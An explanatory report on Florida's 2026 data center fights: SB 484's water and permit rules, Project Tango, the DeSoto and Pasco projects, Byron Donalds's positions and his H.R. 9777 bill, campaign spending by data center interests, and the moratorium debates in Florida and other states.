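The first estimate of water use for Double Branch, the project that Pasco County blocked, was close to the national average. Switching to closed-loop cooling cut the developer's estimate by 98 percent.

Jon Brown, the chief executive of DCIP Group, said its 800-acre project in DeSoto County, an inland farming area in southwest Florida, could use zero to 3 million gallons of water a day, depending on the design, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto County fast-tracked data center project, now commissioners may hit pause* (2026). He acknowledged that many people would find this answer unsatisfying. The table divides the 3 million gallons by the 4,000 MW of gas turbines that DCIP might install, and Project Tango's water limit by the 600 MW its developer requested.

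Palm Beach County's water utility counts one home as using 5,600 gallons a month, or about 185 a day. By that measure, a 100 MW data center would use as much water as about 800 homes at the national average rate. DCIP's upper figure would equal the water use of about 16,000 homes.

Pasco residents were debating data centers during one of the Tampa Bay area's worst droughts in decades. The county was under a Phase 3 "Extreme Water Shortage" order through July 1, Cotey reported, and one resident blamed low water levels for the collapse of his well. In a county of well over half a million people, 800 homes' worth of water is a small addition to total demand, but it could still matter to people with wells near the site if the data center pumped its own groundwater. It is also harder to defend while the county is telling residents not to water their lawns.

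### What does SB 484 require before a data center can pump water?

SB 484's water rules are in section 373.262 of the Florida Statutes. They apply only to large-scale data centers, so a smaller project like Double Branch would follow the ordinary permit process.

A water management district must refuse a permit if the withdrawal would harm the area's water resources or if local rules prohibit the use. It is unclear whether a moratorium counts as a prohibition, because it stops a county from processing applications but doesn't necessarily change which uses the zoning allows.

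The district must also require reclaimed water (treated wastewater) in place of some or all of the fresh water when practical. The Florida Legislature's rule applies only if a permitted supply is available and lines with enough capacity already reach the property boundary. The data center must also be able to connect to those lines, and using the water must be environmentally, economically and technically feasible and not conflict with the site's water discharge permit. The section does not make a developer extend a reclaimed water line, so a data center on remote pasture could avoid the requirement.

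Every permit for a large-scale data center requires a hearing, however little water it involves. An applicant requesting an average of 100,000 gallons a day or more must also list every source and use of water, including losses, and submit a conservation plan. The plan must cover recycling cooling water, repairing leaks, using efficient fixtures and training employees. At the national average rate of water use, a data center of about 65 MW would reach that threshold, while a much larger one with fan-cooled closed loops might not.

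If the operator asks to change the permit, the district must treat the request like a new application. This prevents a developer from getting a small permit for closed-loop cooling and then switching to evaporative cooling without a new review.

These rules may not apply to a data center that buys its water from a city or county utility. Florida's permits cover withdrawals, and the utility makes the withdrawal. Section 373.262 does not mention utility customers, so the most natural reading is that such a data center needs no permit of its own and avoids the hearing, the disclosures and the reclaimed water rule. The utility might need a larger permit, but the special rule on changes covers only changes that a data center proposes. No court or agency appears to have decided this question.

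### Who checks the water at Project Tango?

Project Tango, an AI data center proposed for about 200 acres in western Palm Beach County, would get its water from a utility. The site is near Arden, a community of 2,300 homes. The landowner, PBA Holdings, asked the county to approve 3.6 million square feet of buildings, including about a million for the data center.

The county's water utility checked much of what a state permit hearing might otherwise have covered. It limited the site to 100,000 gallons of water a day because the existing pipeline could not carry more, according to Palm Beach County's *Zoning Application Staff Report* (2026). If PBA wanted more, it would probably have to pay for the extra capacity. Under this limit, a 600 MW data center could not rely heavily on evaporative cooling with utility water.

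PBA's cooling plans changed during the hearings. In November 2025, it hoped to cool the data center partly with grey water and send the wastewater to a treatment plant or deep injection wells. By the final hearing in July 2026, its representatives were describing a closed loop that would hold about 600,000 gallons and need no daily replacement, according to WPTV's *Palm Beach County commissioners reject Project Tango AI data center*. Filling the loop would take six days at the utility's limit. County staff wrote in their report for that hearing that PBA had not yet determined how to cool the equipment.

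Residents also feared that the data center would contaminate their water. Staff proposed that floor drains in buildings with cooling loops empty into tanks instead of the public sewer. The tanks would hold at least 125 percent of the coolant in the largest section of the loop that operators could shut off. These precautions are sensible, but they don't show how likely a leak is or which chemicals the coolant would contain.

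The site would also have needed 2,000 gallons of water a minute for firefighting, far more than the utility could supply, so PBA would have had to build its own tanks, pumps and backup power.

### Noise near homes and a school

Data centers make noise mainly through their cooling fans and generators. Palm Beach County limits industrial noise to 75 decibels, and PBA's consultants projected that Project Tango would stay within the county's limits. County staff still wanted more study of noise at the Loxahatchee National Wildlife Refuge, south of the site. The first study projected the data center's noise without including existing sound levels at the refuge, and the second measured those levels but left out the projections.

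The usual decibel scale gives little weight to low-pitched sound, because people hear it less well. Low-pitched sound also passes through walls more easily, so a data center could meet an ordinary limit and still produce a hum that bothers people indoors. Staff proposed separate limits on low-pitched sound, along with annual monitoring.

Staff proposed keeping the data center buildings 850 feet inside the edge of the site, which would reduce the noise reaching neighbors. Arden's homes and Saddle View Elementary School are about 900 feet beyond that edge, across a canal and a wildlife corridor, so they would be about 1,750 feet from the buildings. In open air, sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so the setback would make the noise at the nearest homes nearly 6 decibels quieter than if the buildings stood at the edge of the site. Rules elsewhere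 in the country typically require 500 to 1,000 feet between data centers and homes.

Nick Tsinoremas, who directs the University of Miami's Institute for Data Science and Computing, thought the noise could be "manageable" with enough distance and insulation, according to WUSF's *DeSantis, Trump weigh impact of AI data centers as outrage builds*. He worried more about whether the grid was big enough and how it would hold up in a hurricane.

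SB 484 sets no minimum distance between data centers and schools or homes, though some reports have said it bars data centers near schools. Any such rule has to come from a local government. Palm Beach County's school board wrote to express concern about the "long-term consequences" of a hyperscale data center close to a school, but it had no power under SB 484 to stop one.

### Generators and gas turbines

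A data center that runs on grid power normally keeps generators or batteries for outages. Generators produce exhaust during tests and emergencies, and batteries can catch fire. At Project Tango, staff wanted any battery units to be at least 45 feet from other buildings and 10 feet from each other, and restricted them to lithium iron phosphate, a relatively stable type.

The DeSoto project would run on its own gas turbines, which would produce exhaust whenever it operated. Because it would not draw from the local grid, it would avoid many of the effects on other customers' electricity bills. But its neighbors would live beside up to 4 gigawatts of generation, enough to power millions of homes.

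Michael Cork, a public health researcher at Harvard, studied a gas-powered data center in Virginia using its air permits and a federal health model. He estimated that its fine particle pollution could cause more than $50 million in medical expenses from heart and lung disease in nearby communities. Brown objected that the study was paid for by an environmental group and had not been peer-reviewed, and that the two projects were not comparable.

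Brown's objections are reasons not to apply Cork's dollar figure to DeSoto, because the cost of pollution depends on how many people live downwind and which turbines and filters the operator uses. But the objections do not undermine Cork's more basic point that a data center with its own turbines is "functionally a power plant". DeSoto's neighbors also had no local estimate to use instead.

DeSoto's comprehensive plan prohibits rezoning farmland for power plants. County planners warned that the project, as they understood it, could not comply, although the commissioners might receive further evidence. DCIP argued that the rule covered only plants serving the public and that its turbines would be secondary to the data center. The commissioners accepted this argument, which affects the zoning but not how much the turbines would pollute.

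### Land and wildlife

The effect on land depends on what a data center replaces. DCIP's first 34 acres held a now-closed power plant, but much of the larger project would replace farmland. Its first data center would be on a tree-lined road among cattle ranches. Pasco residents feared for livestock and wildlife because developers would probably look for large undeveloped properties.

Project Tango would eventually replace a concrete plant and an asphalt plant now on its site. Palm Beach County's staff found no effect on native vegetation and no known significant environmental problem beyond what the county code covers. They proposed shielding the lights to protect the refuge and the wildlife corridor.

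Residents raised other concerns at the July 2 hearing, including a bald eagle nest, saltwater getting into drinking water, higher home insurance rates and heat from the buildings. The staff report contains no measurements that would confirm these concerns or rule them out. The buildings would give off heat because the electricity they use turns into heat, but the effect on temperatures in Arden would depend on the cooling design and the wind.

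### Would the tax revenue make up for it?

Property tax is the strongest local argument for a data center. Florida counties tax business equipment as well as land and buildings, and a data center's servers can be worth far more than the building. Stet News' *Project Tango Take 2* (2026) reports that PBA valued a complete data center and warehouse complex on its land at $34.5 billion, more than any other property in the county. At that value, each dollar of tax per $1,000 of value would raise $34.5 million a year.

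That valuation may be unreliable because it came from a landowner pursuing legal claims over the same land, and it assumed that someone would fill the buildings with expensive equipment. Servers also lose value quickly, so the revenue would fall unless the operator kept replacing them.

DeSoto County needs the money more than Palm Beach County does. Its poverty rate is just under 22 percent, compared with 12 percent for the state, and its citrus production has dropped by 90 percent in a decade, largely because of disease. County officials hoped that a data center would pay for services and infrastructure they had struggled to afford. Alexandria Reed, a resident of Arcadia, asked what assurance people had that the revenue would cover the project's costs to the county. There appears to be no independent estimate comparing the two.

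The state raised a similar objection to the project that Fort Meade approved. Alex Kelly, the commerce secretary, wrote to the mayor that the project was flawed "in its public facility planning", as quoted by Busch. Public facilities include water, sewers and roads. If a city underestimates how much capacity a project needs, it may have to spend some of the new tax revenue on expanding them.

### How many people would work there?

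PBA said Project Tango would "increase employment opportunities" for the county's western communities. But in the same application, it asked to build far fewer parking spaces than the standard requirement because the data center would have a "low number of employees". The standard is one space per 250 square feet, which would have meant about 4,100 spaces. PBA wanted one per 2,000 square feet, or about 516.

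The project's traffic figures also imply a small workforce. The data center, at about a million square feet, would generate a projected 593 net trips a day, or fewer than 300 round trips, including visitors and deliveries. So roughly 300 people at most would drive there to work each day. The warehouses in the same plan would produce about twice as much traffic per square foot. Neighbors may well prefer the quieter roads, but a county that wants jobs would do better with warehouses.

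Construction would employ more people for a limited time. The traffic review assumed that Project Tango would be finished by 2035, so the work could last years. A data center might also attract other companies, as Tsinoremas suggested, but that benefit is harder to predict than the number of people who would work there.

### What the state gives up

Florida exempts the largest data centers from sales tax on construction, materials and technology. The state created the exemption in 2017 for data centers of at least 15 MW. A company first gets a temporary certificate that lasts up to five years after construction starts. According to *FL governor's race* (Putterman, 2026), it can make the exemption permanent by investing $150 million and meeting the power threshold, subject to a review every five years.

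The tax exemption was due to close to new applicants in June 2027. In June 2025, legislators extended it by ten years and raised the threshold to 100 MW. DeSantis signed the extension less than six months before he proposed ending subsidies for hyperscale data centers. SB 484 left the exemption in place, so a 60 MW data center is large enough to face the 2026 law's restrictions but too small to qualify for the exemption.

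Florida's state sales tax is 6 percent, so the tax break saves a company $60 million when it spends $1 billion on otherwise taxable equipment, and the company saves again when it replaces its servers. The state loses most of that revenue, while the county collects the property tax. A project can therefore look better to its county than to Florida as a whole.

The state loses that money only if the company would have come without the exemption. In 2025 Jay Collins, then a state senator, sponsored a bill to remove the deadline to apply for it. When asked in committee how many data centers the exemption had produced, he said Florida needed to remain competitive. That may be true, but it does not show that the exemption changed any company's decision.

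### Why did secrecy become a grievance?

Residents near Project Tango could find out who owned the land but not who would use the data center. "Project Tango" was a code word that the county's Business Development Board had assigned to an unidentified company, according to WLRN's *Dueling owners go to court over Project Tango in Palm Beach County* (2026). Shore (2026) wrote in *Residents wanted 'real information' on Project Tango* that secret meetings and messy voting procedures also caused distrust. One speaker at the July 2 hearing complained that a nondisclosure agreement prevented questions.

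Secrecy about the operator kept residents from looking up its record on noise or water at other sites. They also could not tell whether a promise from PBA would bind the company that eventually ran the data center.

The county's hurry caused similar resentment in DeSoto. Misty Servia, the planning director, wrote in May that staff were moving quickly at the commissioners' direction and did not "have time to go through the normal review and comment process". According to AI-generated notes from a meeting between planners and DCIP, someone suggested holding a neighborhood meeting online "to manage potential opposition". Brown later pointed out that the county was using a program meant to speed up qualifying economic projects.

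The House cut a ban on nondisclosure agreements from SB 484. The ban would have voided any agreement, signed from July 2026, that stopped a public agency from telling residents about a potential data center. An agency that broke the rule would have faced a fine of up to $1,000. The Florida Legislature defined "agency" to include private organizations acting for an agency, so the ban might have applied to development boards that recruit companies for a county. Project Tango's opponents in Wellington had been following the bill, according to *Florida lawmakers pass bill to regulate tech companies’ data centers* (Perez and Torres, 2026).

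The enacted law limits secrecy more narrowly. Any company considering a move or expansion in Florida can ask an economic development agency to keep its plans confidential for 12 months. Most companies can then ask for another 12 months, but data center developers no longer can. Confidentiality ends early if the information comes out some other way.

A year is still long enough for a company to get a zoning decision before its name becomes public. It could request confidentiality in January, have a landowner apply for zoning in March and get a decision in the fall. Residents would see the proposed buildings in the zoning application but not the name of the company behind them.

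### Where the three projects stand

In August, when its status was last clear, Fort Meade's project still faced two lawsuits and a recall campaign. A residents' committee had submitted petitions on July 15 to remove the mayor and two city commissioners, according to *Fort Meade recall committee submits petitions to remove mayor, commissioners* (Bayron, 2026). The outcomes of the recall and the lawsuits are unclear.

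DeSoto's commissioners turned against the expansion they had tried to speed up and had exempted from their moratorium. They rejected a rezoning in late October, with another vote still to come (Herman, 2026, *DeSoto County rejects data center rezoning, with another vote ahead*). The project was blocked again on October 28 (WGCU, 2026, *DeSoto data center proposal blocked again Wednesday night*). The commissioners had rezoned the first 34 acres separately in March, and that approval presumably still stands.

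Project Tango has grown despite losing its main vote. On July 15, Palm Beach County's commissioners rejected PBA's request 5–1, although their staff had recommended approval with conditions. PBA challenged the decision on August 5 under a state process in which a special magistrate hears a land-use dispute and reports back to the commissioners. PBA argued that the project met every written standard and that the commissioners had given in to "public hysteria".

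The July vote left in place the site's earlier approval for about 2 million square feet of industrial buildings. On October 7, county staff used that approval to let PBA expand its data center space from 200,000 square feet to nearly 700,000 without needing a vote by the commissioners, according to Engelhardt (2026) in *Project Tango grows*.

Ten days earlier, a lawyer for the project had warned that a denial would expose the county to "catastrophic financial liability", Engelhardt (2026) reported in November in *Project Tango lawyer threatened county*. But staff had told commissioners before the July vote that PBA could seek changes this way even if they refused the larger project, so the threat may not have been decisive, despite its timing.

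Residents won when the commissioners rejected the application, but they may have lost some protection as a result. The 850-foot setback, the low-frequency noise limits and the annual monitoring were all conditions on that application. It is unclear whether staff attached similar conditions in October.

The site could also get a second data center. WPB Logistics, which owns 60 acres there, wants to replace an approved warehouse with about 1.16 million square feet of data center space. Staff were still reviewing that request in August and acknowledged that they could approve it without a commission vote. With PBA's expansion, the site would have about 1.86 million square feet of data center space, 80 percent more than the commissioners rejected in July.

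## What did Byron Donalds oppose, and what did he propose instead?

Donalds opposed a statewide moratorium on data centers but favored slowing the construction of new ones. He took this position at a campaign event in Clearwater on July 24, 2026, according to WUSF's *Byron Donalds opposes a statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026).

Donalds objected on economic grounds. New York had enacted a one-year moratorium that month, the first state to do so, and he said this signaled to businesses that "this is not a place to invest capital." He thought Florida could strike a balance under existing state law. Under that law, he said, "utility bills for Floridians will not go up" if someone builds a hyperscale data center, and the developer has to get a consumptive use permit for its water.

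Both claims were too strong. Two weeks later, PolitiFact rated his similar claim about rates Half True. A data center that buys water from a city or county utility may not need its own permit. WUSF's report included no specific measure for slowing construction, and SB 484 does not limit how many companies can build or how fast.

The rules he cited in Clearwater were state rules. His clearest statements in favor of local control came later in the summer.

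### How his position developed

Donalds thought Florida could have AI data centers without harm to residents, according to Ground News's (2026) summary of a February 19 story by the news site Florida Politics. He wanted the centers to use alternative sources of electricity and stay away from residential areas, and he said they could not raise the price of a kilowatt-hour.

In March the White House proposed a national AI framework that would replace differing state laws with a single federal standard, which divided Florida Republicans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration* (2026). President Donald Trump had endorsed Donalds, but on June 1 Donalds told an audience in Miami that on AI "the states do need to lead". He did not want to rely on Congress, where he said it was "so difficult getting good policy through". He also promised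 to revisit DeSantis's failed AI Bill of Rights, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump-endorsed Byron Donalds splits with the president on AI policy* (2026).

Also in June, the Miami Herald reported that Donalds had told an audience at Florida Gulf Coast University that data centers should generate their own power, be set back from homes and ranches, and not damage the state's waters. But he said someone would have to store the data, and asked whether Florida wanted to do it or leave it to Northern Virginia and California.

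Donalds made these conditions a campaign promise in an advertisement that month. He told voters that they did not want to pay for AI data centers and said, "when I'm governor, you won't". The advertisement ended with a warning that no one would build a data center unless Floridians and their pocketbooks were protected (Commander, 2026, *Byron Donalds may soon face first big test as Florida governor*).

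Donalds announced his federal bill on July 20. Two days later he wrote on X, "No protections for ratepayers and the environment = no data center," and called this "the law on the books in Florida", PolitiFact reported. That overstates SB 484, which has special rules for water permits but doesn't require projects to pass a general environmental test before construction.

Around the start of September, Donalds made his support for local control over data centers explicit. In an interview clip posted as Grabien's *You Don’t Protect Our Water, You’re Not Building a Data Center*, he said local governments would make these decisions, "not Tallahassee". His campaign said in a statement quoted in WPTV's *Data centers divide Florida governor's race as voters question the AI boom* that if communities did not want data centers, "there will be no data centers in those communities". That put him at odds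 with Trump, who warned the same week that places rejecting data centers could end up "backwards and poor".

After winning the election, Donalds repeated his campaign promise on X, writing, "If a local community says no data center, then no data center." He added that Florida would protect water, electric bills and residential neighborhoods. A proposed data center in Auburndale soon became the first test of that promise.

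Three parts of Donalds's position hardly changed between February and November: he wanted Florida to accept some data centers, he said other customers should not pay for their electricity, and he wanted them kept away from homes. By June he had added a condition about water. He later promised a local veto, which is much stronger than a preference for distance from homes because it would let a community refuse a project that met all his other conditions.

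Donalds's remarks about who should make the rules can be reconciled. In June he was mostly talking about AI regulation, such as protecting people's names and likenesses, and in September about where companies could build. A state can set minimum protections and still let counties refuse projects. But he didn't mention SB 180 in any of these statements, though the law may currently limit the choice he has promised communities.

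### What his federal bill would require

The bill is H.R. 9777, the *Protecting Ratepayers Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. Dates in the draft's file suggest work on it began by June 24, before David Jolly, the Democratic candidate, called for a moratorium in mid-July, so it was probably not just a reply to him.

Under the bill's main rule, starting 180 days after it became law, a private company could not build, own, operate or maintain a data center unless the site got all its electricity and water, including backup supplies, from sources separate from the grid and the public water system.

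H.R. 9777 covers new and existing data centers with a power demand of 5 MW or more. That includes facilities much smaller than the hyperscale data centers WPTV said the bill was about. SB 484's threshold is 50 MW, so a project like the one Pasco County blocked at Double Branch would be exempt from the state's special rules but would have to comply with H.R. 9777. The federal bill regulates only private entities, so data centers that a government owns and runs would be exempt.

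A data center could use a power plant outside its own property, as long as the supply was separate from the grid. That requirement would probably rule out buying power from an ordinary utility plant, even a new one that the data center paid for.

Going off the grid also means building spare capacity. A hypothetical 100 MW data center running on 25 MW gas turbines would need four turbines at full load, a fifth to cover maintenance and perhaps a sixth in case another fails during that maintenance. With all six, the company would buy 150 MW of equipment to supply 100 MW.

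The 180-day deadline would be hardest on existing data centers, which would have to stop operating if they missed it. Duke estimates that a new gas plant could take six to eight years, though smaller generators can be ready sooner. Read literally, the bill is harsher on existing data centers than the statewide moratorium Donalds opposed, which would have stopped only new construction.

This would affect Florida less than other states. Florida had 51.2 MW of operating capacity in Cleanview's August records, enough for at most ten data centers of 5 MW or more. Virginia would have far more data centers to convert or close.

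The water rule has similar problems. It applies to "all" water, so even a data center with a closed cooling loop would need a private source for its restrooms. Project Tango, which had planned to use county water, would have had to find another supply.

In Florida, a private supply would often mean wells. Large data centers would then clearly come under SB 484's permit rules, but the bill could also increase pumping near people who rely on their own wells. The bill does not define "public water system", so there is some doubt about whether a data center could still use reclaimed water from a public utility.

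H.R. 9777 names no agency to enforce these rules, sets no penalty for breaking them, and includes no waivers. Its electricity rule closely resembles one in the *GRID Act* (2026), an earlier U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Hawley's bill provides for a federal "Zero Rate Effect Certificate", which has no equivalent in Donalds's bill.

The bill has made little progress. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9777 (119th)*, a legislative tracking page. It had no cosponsors and no roll-call votes as of early September, according to PRIA's *Protecting Ratepayers Act*, another tracker. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, when Donalds will be leaving for Tallahassee.

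A different bill with a similar name has advanced further. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced H.R. 9340, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), on June 18. It would create a federal standard for recovering the full cost of grid upgrades from the large customers that need them. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which also holds Donalds's bill, announced its approval of the Evans bill in *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*. The Evans bill is closer to SB 484 than Donalds's bill is, because data centers could stay on the grid if they paid for the upgrades they need.

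### How the bill differs from Trump's pledge

Donalds presented H.R. 9777 as a way to turn Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge into law. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI accepted the pledge on March 4, 2026. On July 23, the day before Donalds spoke in Clearwater, Trump announced that 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data center developers and 23 governors had joined them, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*. The utilities included NextEra Energy, the parent of Florida Power & Light. The governors were all Republicans, but they did not include DeSantis.

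The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) contains five commitments. Companies will build, bring or buy new power supplies and pay the full cost. They will pay for the grid upgrades their data centers need. They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment reserved for them whether or not they use them. They will also hire and train local workers and, whenever possible, make backup generators available when the grid is short of power.

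| | Ratepayer Protection Pledge | H.R. 9777 | SB 484 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Those who sign | Private data centers of 5 MW or more | For electricity, customers of 50 MW or more that buy from investor-owned utilities |
| Electricity | Can use the grid, but must pay for new supply and upgrades | Nothing from the grid | Can use the grid, but must pay the full cost of service |
| Water | No commitment | Nothing from the public water system | Special permit rules for large-scale data centers |
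| Legal force | Voluntary | None unless Congress passes it | In force |

The pledge is therefore written for data centers that usually stay connected to the grid, while H.R. 9777 would disconnect them. A company with no grid power has no utility rate to negotiate and may be unable to help the grid during a shortage. Yet section 4 of the bill would give Trump's proclamation about the pledge "the full force and effect of law".

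It is unclear what section 4 would add. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), describes the companies' commitments in its introduction. Its two operative paragraphs only declare that the pledge carries out national policy and record that seven companies accepted it. A court might not find an enforceable duty in either one, so nearly all of the bill's practical effect would come from the off-grid rule.

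For now, enforcement of the pledge depends mostly on the states. Jeff Dennis, who leads the Electricity Customer Alliance, told NOTUS that the new signatories could help because utilities and governors work with the institutions that can "give teeth to it". In Florida, that institution is the Public Service Commission, which already must apply SB 484. Dennis also said getting data centers to bring their own power had been harder to work out, partly because utilities disagree about whether their customers may buy power directly from the market.

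### Would companies accept these terms?

Donalds told the Associated Press in an interview that developers are "more than willing" to pay their own utility costs if that lets them build (Brown, 2026, *Trump-backed hopeful to succeed DeSantis unveils plan to protect local water*). Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said companies normally push for the best utility deal they can get, but were offering to pay more because they feared losing their "social license to operate".

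Paying a higher utility bill is also a much smaller demand than leaving the utility altogether. The companies' support for the pledge is good evidence that they will accept higher bills, but weak evidence about whether they will accept leaving.

Another objection is that strict rules will drive data centers abroad. Mehran Basiratmand of Florida Atlantic University, who once chaired the policy board of what he described as the state's largest data center, doubted this because many other countries are also resisting data centers. He called the bill "a move in the right direction" and expected it to encourage companies to consider alternative energy. His answer does not cover competition between U.S. states, which was Donalds's argument against a Florida moratorium, but a federal rule would apply equally in every state.

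The bill would protect other customers from higher electricity costs better than SB 484 can, because a data center with no grid connection cannot leave a utility with the unpaid costs of a power plant. The data center could still compete with utilities for natural gas and push up fuel prices. Other customers would also lose a large new buyer that might help pay for existing lines and plants.

H.R. 9777 might leave people who live near data centers worse off. It has no limits on noise or exhaust, and the gas turbines planned for DeSoto County's data center would have met its electricity rule. Donalds would address this problem by moving data centers away from population centers. He told the Associated Press that he would focus on that as governor, and on making data centers more efficient.

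### Who paid to support him

Reports in July usually put industry money behind Donalds at more than $5 million. WUSF reported that data center supporters had donated that much to his campaign, out of more than $22 million in contributions that year. Jason Garcia, an investigative journalist who publishes the newsletter Seeking Rents, counted the same amount, but in *Chink in the armor* he said that data center interests had spent it "supporting" Donalds, which can include advertising by groups that his campaign does not control.

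Garcia (2026) reports in *Data center interests have put $30 million into Florida campaigns* that these interests had spent more than $6 million supporting Donalds by October 15, including both direct donations and advertising. That was about a fifth of the more than $30 million they had spent on all Florida races. More than $11 million went to Republican legislative campaigns and just over $1.3 million to Democratic ones.

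Garcia compiled the totals from state election records and his own research into the donors. He counted four main groups as data center interests: Florida's big electric utilities, technology companies such as Meta and Google, wealthy AI investors, and real estate developers pursuing data center projects. Each company's total includes gifts from its owners, senior executives and affiliates.

The biggest donors by far were the parent companies of Florida Power & Light, Duke Energy Florida and Tampa Electric, which have a clear interest in selling power to data centers. John Ketchum, chief executive of Florida Power & Light's parent, NextEra, told investors on October 1 that the company would announce a large project in Florida by the end of the year. But utilities also need state decisions on rates and power plants, and they would probably give to leading candidates even if nobody wanted to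 build a data center. Garcia's total is therefore better understood as money from donors with a stake in data centers than as money given because of data centers.

American Mission Florida, a political committee with a more direct link to AI, spent more than $2 million on advertising for Donalds in the primary. All its money came from Leading the Future, a national political committee funded mainly by billionaire investors in OpenAI. The Miami Herald reported on June 1 that Donalds had received at least $5 million from Leading the Future alone. That is hard to reconcile with Garcia's later count of a little over $2 million in advertising by the group's Florida committee.

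David Jolly made the money a campaign issue. In a July 14 speech in Lakeland, posted by his campaign, he said technology companies wanted to build before Florida had proper environmental rules. "They are using their money to make sure they get to do that," he said, adding that he worried Donalds was aware of it. Jolly's advertisements later told viewers to "Say no to Data Center Donalds."

In response, Gates McGavick, the Donalds campaign's communications director, told WPTV that Donalds had consistently said that "no ratepayer or environmental protections means no data centers", and accused Jolly of "cheap talk". Neither that reply nor Donalds's July 22 posts addressed the donations.

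The donations do not show why Donalds opposed a statewide moratorium. His position suited his donors, but they may have supported him because he already held it. Some of his other positions did not suit them. H.R. 9777 would stop the utilities, his side's largest industry donors, from selling power to any private data center of 5 MW or more. The bill has no cosponsors, so it may not threaten them. His promise of a local veto is a more serious risk to them because it concerned what he would do in an office he was likely to win.

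### Did data centers affect the election?

Donalds won the Republican primary on August 18 against ten opponents. With 92 percent of the expected vote counted, he had 47.9 percent and Lieutenant Governor Jay Collins had 25.1 percent, according to Jordan (2026). Official results in the Florida Division of Elections' *2026 Primary Election* (2026) show that Jolly won the Democratic primary with 60.95 percent.

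The general election on November 3 was much closer. Donalds received 4,135,955 votes (50.0 percent) to Jolly's 4,030,579 (48.7 percent), a margin of about 105,000 votes in a state Trump had carried by 13 points two years earlier. Donalds's running mate was Bryan Avila, the state senator who had filed SB 484.

Donalds had led by 4 to 6 points in the most recent polls, according to *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor* (Cameron and Commander, 2026). They thought affordability had shaped the race more than anything else, and treated data centers as one part of that issue, along with property insurance and taxes. Frustration with the Trump administration also hurt Donalds. Because so many factors could explain the narrow result, it is poor evidence about data centers in particular.

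A University of North Florida survey of 848 likely Florida voters from July 8 to 17 found that 68 percent opposed an AI data center in their local area and 28 percent favored one, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. A national Economist/YouGov poll in late August found 63 percent opposed and 19 percent in favor. Among Republicans, 52 percent were opposed, so Donalds could not treat this as only a Democratic concern.

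In exit polls, large majorities of November voters also opposed building data centers in their communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters. Climate Power, the advocacy group that released the poll, had an interest in that finding, and a party can have an advantage on an issue that changes few votes.

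No public poll appears to have measured how many Floridians chose a candidate because of data centers. Answers to the University of North Florida's question also don't clearly separate the two candidates' supporters, because a voter who wanted no data center nearby could have chosen Jolly for his one-year pause or Donalds for his promise that communities could refuse.

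## What are the arguments for and against a statewide moratorium?

Supporters of a statewide moratorium argue that Florida should not approve large data centers until it has adequate rules for them. Opponents, including Donalds, say that state law already protects residents and that a pause would drive investment away. Three of his rivals for governor promised to stop data centers, though one would have blocked only certain projects.

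### What the candidates proposed

At a rally in Lakeland on July 14, the day Pasco County adopted its own pause, Democratic nominee David Jolly called for an immediate one-year halt to data center construction. He gave three reasons, according to The Ledger, Lakeland's newspaper. First, he said Florida lacked environmental protections, and he mentioned growth management rules from the 1980s that Republican governors had since erased. Second, he said the state lacked labor protections and the economic benefit was not worth the investment. Third, he cited AI's own effect on privacy and safety. The Ledger's account of the rally gives no minimum size for the data centers covered and no rules that would have to be in place before the halt ended.

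Paul Renner, a Republican and former speaker of the Florida House, proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers after the Legislature passed SB 484. In a statement from his campaign for governor, he called the bill "likely the best we can expect" from legislators and wanted further guarantees that utility bills would not rise. He set no end date for the moratorium, which might never have ended if it had to last until someone could guarantee stable bills.

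James Fishback, another Republican, promised to stop any data center that "jacks up our electric bills or threatens our water supply", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Florida Republicans Protest Data Centers Despite Trump Admin Push*. A project that would do neither could go ahead immediately. This is close to Donalds's position that there should be no data center without protections for ratepayers and the environment. Someone would still have to decide in advance whether a project would raise bills, and the experts in Duke's tariff case could not agree on that.

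### What other states have done

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, imposed her state's moratorium by executive order while a stricter bill from the legislature awaited her decision. Maine's legislature had passed a bill in April, but it never became law. The table gives the terms reported in Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026).

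| | New York's order | New York legislature's bill | Maine's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | 50 MW | 20 MW | 20 MW |
| What it pauses | Environmental permits from one state agency | State permits | State and local applications |
| Length | Until a state environmental review is finished | One year | Until November 1, 2027 |
| Status | In force since July 14, 2026 | Passed June 4; unsigned as of December 2 | Vetoed April 24 |

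New York's pause has no fixed deadline. People usually describe it as lasting a year because Hochul expects the environmental review to take about that long. Her order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research, as well as any project whose permit application was complete by July 14. It does not affect local permits.

The visible effects so far are mostly procedural. Projects with incomplete applications have to wait while state agencies study the industry, draft guidance for local governments and consider new water rules. As of May, New York's grid operator had requests from data centers for nearly 12,000 MW, but there appears to be no public count of how many data centers the order has stopped or how many developers have left the state. Some legislators want the state to go further. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium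 Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported on a rally for the bill on December 2, when it was still on its way to the governor.

In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project in Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill. The House voted 72–65 to override the veto, about 20 votes short of the required two-thirds, according to Budion (2026) in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*. Mills still wanted the state to start studying large data centers without delay, and she signed a law excluding them from state business tax incentives, according to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*.

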